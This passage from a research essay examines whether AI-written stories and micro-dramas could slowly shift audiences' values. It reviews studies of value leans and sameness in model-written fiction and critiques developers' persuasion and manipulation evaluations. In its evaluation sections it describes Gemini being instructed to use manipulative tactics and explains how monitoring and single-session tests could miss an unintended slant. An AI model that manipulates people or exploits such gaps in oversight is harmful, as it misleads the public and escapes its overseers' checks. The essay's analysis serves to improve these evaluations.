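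This feedback comes from a crowd, so it favours the taste of the majority or of the people who comment most. A companion chatbot responds to one person, so it is the closest thing in wide use to a story made to order.

Producers are also adapting stories for different countries. An innovation specialist at the broadcaster Mango TV told Xinhua that AI changes the jokes, costumes and settings for foreign viewers while preserving the core plot. Gerbner would worry most about this combination, since the stories would differ only on the surface. Regional tastes limit this sameness to some extent. Huang reports that Latin American and German viewers favour crime and revenge, while younger viewers in Southeast Asia prefer fantasy.

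### Crowding and testing

Simon and Altay's argument about scarce attention fits the Chinese market well. Xinhua cites DataEye's estimate that 98.7% of AI short dramas lose money, and describes thousands of similar shows competing for the same algorithmic slots. The founder of one AI drama studio told Yicai that AI short dramas were about to die (*12万部涌入，AI短剧杀疯了*, 2026). Live-action titles cost about ten times as much as AI titles, but around the 2026 Spring Festival they drew about 1,250 times as many plays each, so a yuan spent on live action bought over a hundred times as many plays. This comparison overstates live action's advantage, because thousands of carelessly made AI titles lower the AI average.

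The reply is that a commissioner doesn't need most titles to succeed. On Douyin, about 0.475% of the AI and comic dramas added in the first half of the year passed 100 million plays. If each of a commissioner's titles had that chance independently, the chance of at least one such hit among *n* titles would be

1 − (1 − 0.00475)ⁿ

which reaches 90% at about 480 titles. At 50,000 to 100,000 yuan each, they would cost roughly $4 million to $7 million. All 480 could have different characters and settings and the same moral, and hardly anyone would see the failures. Explosive Media did something similar on a tiny scale when it tried Lego figures after eight months of little-watched videos with presenters.

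This calculation overstates what the commissioner could achieve, since a compulsory moral may make a serial duller and successful teams probably have skills that money can't quickly buy. From play counts, the commissioner can learn within days which version people want to watch, but not which version makes them value obedience more. A commissioner who kept changing the serial to attract more viewers might even end up removing the moral.

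One hit wouldn't create a pattern, because its 100 million plays would be less than a thousandth of the total of at least 105 billion. To produce a tenth of Douyin's hits at average odds, the commissioner would need about 22,000 titles every six months, which would cost roughly $165 million to $330 million. A large state could afford that but would struggle to keep so many productions secret. A platform could achieve a similar shift by adjusting its ranking, without commissioning any titles.

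## What values AI-written stories carry and whether they move readers

If a model strongly favors certain values by default, it could give thousands of serials the same moral without anyone asking for it. Researchers can check for this more easily than Gerbner's group could study television, because they can generate thousands of stories in a few days and change one word of the prompt at a time. They have found that AI stories are very similar to one another, but it is less clear what values the stories share and whether readers absorb them.

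### A festival in every village

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt was "Write a 1500 word potential American story", with the nationality changed for each country. In the typical American story, a woman worn out by the big city returns to her home town, where people are leaving or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. In one story for Ghana, smartphones have made the young forget their traditions, and the protagonist brings them back with a festival. Some Indian protagonists leave their village to get an education, but many return. The stories have almost no romance and play down real conflicts.

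Like the obedience serials, these stories share a pattern that nobody asked for. As a group, they favour tradition and stability over ambition and change. The study's design exaggerates this pattern, though, because a request for a "Norwegian story" specifies only a nationality and so invites a story about heritage. Rettberg and Wigers also didn't give human writers the same prompt. They point out that Hallmark films, a sentimental American genre, were very alike long before AI, so a viewer who switched from those films to these stories might encounter much the same values.

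Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison with newer models in *StoryScope*. They took 10,272 published short stories, used a model to turn each into a writing prompt, and gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The resulting collection of 61,608 stories averaged almost 5,000 words each. Another model then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether the protagonist's own choices settle the ending. People who checked a sample of 240 answers mostly agreed with the model.

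| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Protagonist's choices settle the ending | 69% | 46% |
| Ending favours inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

The endings in which a character accepts her situation fit what Rettberg and Wigers found, since she usually leaves it unchanged. But protagonists in AI-written stories also make more of their own decisions than those in human-written stories, so the AI-written stories don't simply encourage passivity.

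The lean toward acceptance is also a matter of degree. If a viewer watches 1,000 stories and AI comes to write half of them, the number that end in acceptance would rise from 270 to 370 on these figures. That is a real change in what she watches, though most AI stories would still end some other way, and many human stories end in acceptance too.

Editing the prose of AI-written stories probably wouldn't remove their lean toward certain values. Russell and colleagues had clichés and overwritten passages edited out of 278 Gemini stories, and a classifier that used only narrative features still identified them as AI-written almost as well as before.

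AI stories tend to state their morals, which may make them less persuasive. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) cites psychological research suggesting that values a story only implies can persuade people more than explicit moral instruction. Listeners in Rwanda seem to have resisted the wise man's lectures more than the love story. A model that learned to leave out the moral could therefore influence readers more, and its slant would be harder to spot.

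AI stories do not always end calmly either. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) compared over 1,200 stories and found that characters in AI stories had friendlier relationships and less conflict than those in human stories. But when *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) gave several models the same opening to a Chinese genre story, they continued it with very similar plots full of battles. Most AI micro-dramas are Chinese, so English stories about villages may be a poor guide to what their viewers see.

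### How alike the stories are

Gerbner's theory depends on people seeing the same patterns, so similarity between AI-written stories matters even when the values they share are hard to name. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) measured this similarity using 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers. Human judges read three stories written from the same prompt and decided which of two was closer in plot to the third. When a model had written the third story, they chose a story by a different model over a human one 91% of the time. An automated version with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, gave similar results.

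AI-written stories resemble each other even when they come from different companies' models. The human stories came from many people, which could explain why they vary more than stories by a single model, but not why different companies' models write similar stories. Telling the models what to avoid, or raising the setting that makes their output more random, did little to reduce the similarity.

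Thennal and Hatzel also found that, 73% of the time, people judged a human story to be closer to a model's story than to another human's. This result comes from only 11 sets of stories, but the automated judgements agree for the leading models. These models seem to write something near the average of what people write. Any one of their stories can therefore look typical, and the loss of variety shows only across many of them.

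In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave even less direction, with prompts such as "Write a story". They collected 20,000 stories from four small current models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Just over half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including the names Elias and Mara. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels. A producer who asks for soldiers with rifles in medieval China won't get a story about a lighthouse keeper, but the model still has to choose any details the producer leaves out.

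The lighthouses probably come from a small share of the stories used in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search those stories, and only 3,053 of 78,958 contained any of the 11 words. They suspect that developers pushed models towards a few harmless examples by training them to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, but they haven't tested this. The likely source is more worrying than the lighthouses themselves because, if a pattern in 4% of the examples can come to dominate a model's stories, developers can't predict its default lean by counting the morals in its training data and have to count those in the stories it writes.

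### Boys, girls and bears

Stereotypes in AI-written stories are easier to count than values. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to finish a very short story about a talking animal, such as a bear or a rabbit, whose sex was not given. Across 23,800 stories, the animal was female in 2.2% and male in 40.6%. When 1,327 readers of a data journalism site, who may not be typical of people in general, completed a nearly identical story, the animal was female in 13.4% and male in 39.9%. The models made the animal male about as often as the readers did but female much less often, mostly using "it" or "the bear" instead.

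Finkley and colleagues think efforts to avoid bias may have caused this, and they call neutrality a form of erasure. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65.2% of its stories, a higher share than the older GPT-4o and the highest of the six models.

*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62,873 bedtime stories from 16 models. The prompts differed only in the country, the storyteller and whether the listener was a son or a daughter. Stories for sons used 8.5% more words about agency, such as acting and achieving, and 6.7% fewer about warmth and togetherness. All 15 models with enough usable stories leaned the same way, though one only slightly.

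That difference amounts to about half a word more about agency in a 200-word story, which no parent could notice, and roughly 550 words out of 200,000 over 1,000 bedtime stories. Differences in plot could matter much more. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that AI stories about non-Western children focus disproportionately on heritage and family. Muthukumarana and colleagues also had no human stories for comparison, and parents who make up their own may well stereotype more.

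### What a questionnaire would miss

Testing a model's values by asking it moral questions would take much less work than reading its stories. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested leading models on 116 short moral scenarios. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models gave more weight to care and fairness and less to authority, loyalty and sanctity, which is a liberal profile in American terms. The larger models differed more from the public than the smaller ones did. Rettberg and Wigers cite a similar finding by Tao and colleagues that OpenAI's models leaned by default towards the self-expression values common in English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

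Those answers alone would probably not have led anyone to predict 11,800 stories in praise of tradition. The two results can be reconciled, since a tradition such as a village festival can involve plenty of care without requiring obedience. But a questionnaire clearly can't replace reading the stories. None of the story studies here measured political lean directly, and their main results don't cover what happens to characters who disobey, so it is unknown whether serials written by these models would reward obedience.

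### Blind comparisons with human writers

Even a strong lean in the values of AI stories would matter little if the stories didn't hold people's attention. For *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues had 100 German students write entertaining stories of up to 400 words, and gave the same 100 topics to ChatGPT in September 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. 380 people each read one story without being told that AI might have written it. Readers found the AI stories as novel and enjoyable as the students' stories, but were slightly less absorbed in them (d = 0.21, interval 0.01 to 0.41). The true difference in absorption could be negligible, since the interval's lower end is close to zero.

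Most of the gap seems to come from pronouns. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 2.8% of the students' stories and 0.2% of ChatGPT's, and stories with more personal pronouns absorbed readers more. If pronouns are the cause, a producer could remove much of the disadvantage by asking for a first-person narrator. The students were not professional writers, but GPT-3.5 is now a very old model. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students.

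In a harder test, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had graduates of leading American writing programmes and three AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers compared the excerpts without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the 28 expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, but the 516 general readers tended to think the AI writing was better. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further, or fine-tuned it, on each author's complete works. After this, experts chose the AI excerpt for quality about 58% of the time, and general readers about 70%.

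*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal among experts, from 82.7% for the human writers to 62% for AI, but the set-up is so similar that the result probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. Fine-tuning a model on an author and generating a novel's worth of raw text cost a median of $81.

These results make it hard to argue that ordinary audiences will reject AI fiction because it is badly written. They don't show that AI fiction persuades readers, because liking an excerpt is different from changing one's mind after a whole story. Fine-tuning might weaken the default lean, since a model trained on one novelist could pick up that novelist's plot habits along with the style, but a 450-word excerpt is too short to tell.

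### Whether a label helps

Telling people that AI wrote a story could make them more guarded. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as Creative Artificial Intelligence* (Appel, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Messingschlager and Appel in which people read the same story under different labels. An AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present, but not in science fiction about machines. The effect on present-day stories was about d = 0.45, roughly twice the gap between ChatGPT's stories and the students'. A 2023 dissertation found no such effect, and Chinese readers in another study rated a poem more highly when they thought AI had written it. A label therefore might not put off Chinese viewers, the largest audience for AI drama.

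In a more recent study, *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named Claude and 4.37 when there was no label. These differences could easily be chance, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect. Readers did believe the label, since they guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write when it named a human and 6 minutes when it named Claude. But 14% of the original 300 participants couldn't correctly recall the stated author minutes after seeing the label.

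A drowsy viewer two hundred episodes into a series would presumably remember even less. These experiments measured absorption and ratings, so they don't show whether a label reduces a story's effect on attitudes. If the label works by making readers less absorbed, it should reduce that effect somewhat, as Green and Brock's reading instructions did.

### Stories about the reader's own life

AI can also write a story about the person reading it, which no broadcaster could do. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report on two possible climates in 2050, some read letters from a stranger living in each future, and some read letters that seemed to come from their own child and included the child's name and location. Both kinds of letter made parents feel more concern for future generations.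 Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to a tree-planting charity, and the child's letters did no better than the stranger's.

The analysis left out 768 people who hadn't read both scenarios, leaving smaller groups for the letters than for the report. Those who finished the letters may therefore have been unusually interested in the subject, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were. So the exclusions can't easily explain why the letters failed.

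Stories that people help write had more success. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their circumstances, invents the start of an event in their own lives, and suggests phrases as they write what happens next. In one trial, 1,007 Americans either used the system to write about a 14-month wait for a specialist caused by cuts to science funding, used it to write about something unrelated, or read an expert-written story about science. A second trial, with 894 people, used the same design with a cyberattack on satellites. The effects below are in standard deviations.

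| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (may be zero) | 0.67 |

The risk felt closer in both trials, but only the second clearly changed what people wanted done about it. That may be partly because the first trial measured attitudes with two questions and the second with seven. In the first trial, the expert-written story was also about a girl cured of cancer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making a story personal.

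Familiarity with the subject also seems to matter. Compared with the expert-written story, the effect on attitudes was 0.32 among people who knew little about science funding and about zero among the others. There were hints of the same pattern in the trials in Rwanda, Uganda and Nigeria. Ashkinaze and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the second trial only partly supported the prediction. The pattern may also help explain why the letters failed, since most American parents have heard a great deal about climate change.

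### Writers who accept the draft

People who write with AI could object to its lean before an audience sees the text, but the evidence suggests they often don't. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions, then to edit an AI version until it reflected their view. In the main study, participants changed the AI version only 23% of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who didn't know which was which thought the AI versions came from people with more extreme opinions.

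Most of the writers said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning them that it might didn't change how often they edited or which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. In another test, AI writing persuaded readers more when it distorted the writer's opinion more.

These results concern how writers come across, and a writer can sound more extreme without becoming so. They are still relevant to fiction because the participants accepted the changes even though they were defending their own opinions. A scriptwriter with 100 episodes to finish in three days has much less reason to revise a model's draft in which the defiant child comes to a bad end.

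None of these experiments measured people's values after months of following an AI-made serial. Participants mostly read or wrote a few hundred words. Estimates of how such a serial affects its audience still have to come from research on television.

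## What current persuasion evaluations test and miss

AI developers usually test persuasion by having people talk to a model and checking whether they changed their minds. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published one of the largest such evaluations, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). It describes nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro, and Google had already published some of the results in its safety reports on that model.

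### One evaluation from start to finish

In one experiment, researchers asked Indian participants whether the government should replace farm subsidies with direct payments to farmers' bank accounts. Each participant rated the idea from 0 to 100. About a third then turned over six cards that all argued for the same side. The rest discussed the policy with Gemini for at least five exchanges, unaware that the researchers had instructed it to persuade them. The researchers also instructed Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, with half of these people, and not to deceive or invent facts with the other half.

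Participants then rated the policy again, and the researchers tested whether they would act on their answer. Participants could sign an anonymous petition for the side they now favoured and donate some or all of their bonus ($3 in the American version) to a campaign group on that side. The group didn't exist, and everyone finished with a debriefing and a compulsory quiz about it.

The other topics followed the same pattern. In finance, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then chose whether to see an adviser and whether to stake a real bonus on their plan. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger but with more side effects, and could spend their bonus on a trial.

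The researchers compared Gemini with the cards using odds ratios:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the share of Gemini's conversation partners who did something, such as change sides, and p₀ is the share of card readers who did. If a third of the first group and a fifth of the second changed sides, the odds would be 0.5 and 0.25, and the ratio would be 2. Changing sides meant crossing the midpoint of the scale, so someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as persuaded, but someone who moved from 10 to 49 did not.

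Gemini did best in finance, where it beat the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to stake their bonus. On policy, it changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the cards, but it had no clear effect on donations. In health, it had no clear effect on either kind of behaviour, and when instructed not to deceive, it strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. This may be because the health cards were more persuasive, since they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on British adults may be a poor guide to the Chinese audience for AI micro-dramas.

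Akbulut and colleagues also had another AI model look for eight manipulative tactics in Gemini's replies about policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't, yet the two groups of participants did not differ detectably in what they came to believe or do. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less persuasion, and attacks on an out-group with more. These correlations are hard to interpret, because Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. How often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how often it succeeds, so Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately.

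### What developers and the EU count as manipulation

Google added a "critical capability level" for manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A critical capability level is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In version 3.1, from April 2026, a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if severe harm is likely to follow. The change has to happen "over the course of interactions with the model".

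Google marks the level as "exploratory" and classes manipulation as a form of misuse. A government-commissioned serial might count as misuse, but its viewers wouldn't be interacting with the model. A default lean that nobody intended would involve neither misuse nor interaction between viewers and the model. In the same version, Google added lower levels for some less extreme risks, including weapons and loss of oversight, but not for manipulation.

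OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed it from the list. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its definition of manipulation covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may address many manipulation risks better than testing them before release.

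Anthropic's policies are similarly split. According to a July 2026 summary by Anthropic, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with regulation, covers harmful manipulation, but the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy don't. Its test differs considerably from DeepMind's. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an outside summary, a model has to run an influence campaign, such as one to discourage voting, on a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents. A version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored within the range for Anthropic's second tier of manipulation risk. But the company thinks the test is saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for it to tell strong models from stronger ones.

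The EU's rules probably explain some of this attention. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, so the code doesn't prevent them from examining entertainment.

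Monitoring works well for organised campaigns because they leave traces such as linked accounts and coordinated posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A studio that used a model to write family serials would look like any other customer. If the model, rather than the studio, introduced an emphasis on obedience into the plots, there would be no misuse to find.

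### What the design fixes in advance

Like most tests of this kind, DeepMind's experiments use a single session and a single model, choose the target belief beforehand, have the participant talk to the model, and measure the effect immediately. None of these features fits slow influence through entertainment well, but some would be much easier to change than others.

The main problem with limiting a test to one session is that the effect may be too small to detect. To reliably detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/d² people in each. DeepMind had roughly 1,100 people for each combination of subject and condition, enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. The viewer in the earlier example shifted by 0.001 per episode, and detecting a shift that small would take 16 million people per group. She retained only a tenth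 of each shift on average, so even after 1,000 episodes her total was 0.1, slightly too small for groups of DeepMind's size to detect. Testing a serial therefore requires a longer study, and probably more people.

Measuring the outcome immediately after a conversation can overstate its effect, most of which disappears within weeks. For a story, an immediate measurement could overstate or understate the effect. Researchers can fix this by contacting participants again later, but they then have to postpone the debriefing, because people who have just passed a quiz on how the researchers tried to influence them are no longer good subjects for a study of lasting influence.

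Evaluators can choose the target belief beforehand for a commissioned serial, because the commissioner knows the moral, but they can't do so for a default lean until somebody has found it. The scoring can also miss effects, because Akbulut and colleagues count only changes in the direction Gemini was pushing. West German television seems to have made East Germans more content with their government, and a test that counted only increased discontent would have recorded no effect.

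The biggest mismatch is that a viewer of an AI-made serial can't question the model, and the model can't adapt to her. In this respect a serial is more like DeepMind's cards than like Gemini. The study compares Gemini with the cards, so it measures what conversation adds to one-sided reading. That is reasonable for a study of chatbots, but even a large effect of fixed content by itself wouldn't show up in the results.

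Counting manipulative tactics would also work badly for entertainment. A thriller whose villain lies, threatens people and invents deadlines might contain most of the eight tactics, while a gentle serial in which obedient children prosper might contain none. Viewers don't talk to the model, though a scriptwriter might. A test could check whether scriptwriters accept the model's plots, as British adults mostly accepted AI versions of their own opinions.

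Testing one model at a time makes sense when the danger is a single very persuasive model. But audiences watch stories from several models and from human writers, and different models write similar stories. If those models' stories favor the same values, comparing two models would show no difference, so evaluations have to compare model stories with human ones.

Google's rules for accepting risk have a related weakness. Once a model has reached a dangerous level, the company may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it treats the extra risk from its own release as probably low. This makes sense for a propagandist who could use another company's model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way about a slant that all their models shared, each could conclude that its own model added very little, even if the combined effect were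 large.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that they tested only text, that one-to-one conversations only partly address society-wide manipulation, and that they didn't assess the use of AI to produce content for influence campaigns. They don't claim to have shown that AI entertainment is safe, and it would be a mistake to treat a good result on their test as proof that it is.

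### Tests that last longer

Two projects have studied more than a single session. In *Talk2AI*, Italian adults had four weekly conversations of ten turns each in spring 2025. Each participant always talked to the same model about the same subject, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view, and said how they would split an imaginary €100 with a charity.

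Asking people how much they have changed is a poor way to detect gradual influence, because they may not notice it. Someone whose views shifted slightly every week could sincerely answer "not at all" four times. The study also had no comparison group without AI. Its interface encouraged participants to challenge the model, and hidden instructions told the model to point out fallacies and keep participants on the subject, so the conversations were very unlike watching a serial.

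Dropout was also severe. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four sessions and 770 (29% of registrants) passed the quality checks. If those who stayed were more interested or patient than those who left, their reactions may not be typical.

A shorter study by DeepMind researchers, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), kept far more of its participants. They asked a chatbot for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Of the 1,107 who finished the first session, 999 finished the last, and the analysis covers 992. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or one that had no information about them.

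Much of the change came from repeated use. Each additional session made people feel closer to the chatbot (d = 0.19) and see it as more competent (d = 0.15), and personalisation didn't speed this up. Over five days these small steps add up to a substantial change, which a single-session study could not have found.

People's general views on chatbots also changed. Their agreement that it is acceptable to tell a chatbot intimate things rose by 0.74 points on the rating scale, and their agreement that it is acceptable to seek friendship from one rose by 0.47. The assigned conversation topics were about human relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a strained friendship, not about chatbots. This is the closest any of these evaluations comes to detecting an unplanned influence, and the researchers found it only because they asked about these views.

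The study had no group that spent the week without a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from participants answering similar questions repeatedly or guessing what the researchers were interested in. The randomized comparisons between chatbots are more reliable. Surprisingly, people whose chatbot remembered them ended up less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them (d = 0.23). This analysis was unplanned, so the finding needs replication.

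Five days is still very short, and both studies used conversation. They show that repeated testing is practical, at least with participants paid $20 an hour, as in *Tailored to you*.

### Attitudes and actions

Most tests of AI persuasion measure attitudes, on the assumption that messages that change attitudes more also change behaviour more. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of this. In the study, 14,779 British adults talked to AI models for about seven minutes about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their real name and email address on a separate website.

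In the first experiment, people the models had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had chatted about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points, but support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

The researchers then compared different models and different ways of instructing them. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Of those eight, filling a conversation with facts changed attitudes most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the approaches raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

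With 15 combinations, these correlations are imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also differed too little in their effect on signing for any correlation to show clearly. However, across the same 15 combinations, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with how much their attitudes changed. A link that strong between attitudes and signing would probably have been visible too.

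Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that persuading opponents and mobilising supporters are different tasks. The change in attitudes came mostly from people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

Entertainment could mobilise people in the same way. A serial might lead parents who already value obedience to punish their children more, without changing how highly they rate obedience, or it might change what people say they value without changing how they bring up their children. The Brazilian studies could measure births but not values, and most story experiments measure opinions but not behaviour. The British results suggest that researchers can't infer one from the other, even when they measure both within minutes of the conversation.

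### Whether short tests rank models correctly

Evaluators can reasonably reply that a capability test doesn't have to reproduce every route to harm. Crash tests cover only a few kinds of collision, but they still help people choose a safer car. A model that is unusually good at persuading people in conversation is probably also good at writing persuasive fiction. If short tests rank models correctly, developers can use them to decide which models need more care, even if the tests can't predict how any of them would affect the public over ten years.

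Akbulut and colleagues can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they look for small changes that might matter if they happened to very many people. Someone worried about entertainment would make the same argument about scale.

DeepMind's study can't show whether short tests rank models correctly, because it tested only one model, Gemini. Its results varied a lot between subjects and countries, but a second model might still have done better than Gemini in all of them. The petition study gives more direct evidence because it compared several models. Their ranking by effect on attitudes was little or no help in predicting their ranking by effect on signatures. This is a reason to distrust rankings based on attitudes alone, but not rankings that include behaviour.

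The limited evidence on effects over time is slightly more encouraging. In the ten-month follow-up of British conversations, AI models were still more persuasive than humans, as they had been on the day of the conversations, but the gap was only 1.5 points and might be due to chance.

A direct test would use several models whose scores for persuasion in conversation clearly differ. Each model would write a serial from the same brief, with the same moral. Researchers would randomly assign viewers to the serials and measure their values and behaviour months later. With five models, the ranking by serial effect would exactly match the ranking by conversation score by chance only once in 120 times. However, the serials' effects might be too similar to rank. A cheaper version could use short stories and take a few weeks. If the models that argue best didn't write the most persuasive short stories,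 there would be little reason to expect conversation scores to predict the effects of serials.

A positive result would be reassuring about commissioned serials, where someone wants to persuade and picks the best tool. It would be much weaker evidence about default leans, which depend on the values a model's stories favour and how many people watch them. The obedience serials in the opening example didn't need a brilliant writer, and a model that argues badly could have a stronger lean than one that argues well.

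For studying default leans, the more useful part of DeepMind's method is that it measures what a model tends to do separately from what effect it has. A developer could add a condition in which the model has no goal, ask it for several thousand stories, and count what happens to the characters who disobey. That would take days, so it could be part of pre-release testing. Researchers could use the count to decide which values to ask viewers about, but, as with Gemini's appeals to guilt, it wouldn't show how much anyone would change.

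## How influence over years could be measured

*Lights, Camera, Impact* (Korobkova, Weinstein and colleagues, 2023) reports that efforts to change a culture through television storylines may take five to twenty years to show large effects, and that funders keep asking how they can tell before then whether anything is working. The most direct way to find out is to assign viewers at random and wait. How practical this is depends mainly on the size of the effect.

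### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers give half their participants the obedience serials and the other half different serials, then compare how highly the two groups rate obedience. If the true difference is d standard deviations, the rule of about 16/d² people per group comes from this formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means it would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. Because d is squared, detecting an effect a tenth as large requires a hundred times as many people.

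Researchers can reduce the number of participants needed, n, by asking the same questions before the trial starts. This multiplies n by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and last answers, so a correlation of 0.7 nearly halves it. Dropout raises n, and so does assigning whole communities, rather than individuals, to the trial's groups, because neighbours resemble each other and each extra neighbour adds less information. Assigning communities multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people interviewed in each community and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between communities. With 50 people per community and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is almost 2.

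| Effect (d) | People per group | With a baseline survey (r = 0.7) | And 30% dropout | And assignment by community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 200 | 290 | 570 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 | 1,140 | 2,270 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 20,000 | 28,600 | 56,600 |

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes a chatbot experiment planned with such calculations. The researchers wanted 90% power to detect a difference of 0.15 and expected a baseline correlation of about 0.7. Their simulations gave a target of 500 people per group. They admit that they had no scientific justification for choosing 0.15. The choice of d affects the result more than any other input, and for entertainment it is mostly a guess.

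A baseline correlation of 0.7 is probably optimistic for values. In the Dutch panel, answers one to three years apart correlated at only 0.53, which would reduce the required sample by 28% instead of 49%. With the sample size unchanged, a correlation of 0.53 would still raise a trial's power from 80% to about 91%, according to the formula in *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023). Longer questionnaires, or two baseline surveys instead of one, should bring the correlation closer to 0.7.

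### Problems that a bigger sample doesn't solve

As with television, researchers can't find an unexposed group, so a trial can only compare more exposure with less. Someone who never opens a drama app may still watch television written with help from the same models. The trial therefore measures the effect of extra viewing, which may be much smaller than the effect of living in a culture full of such stories.

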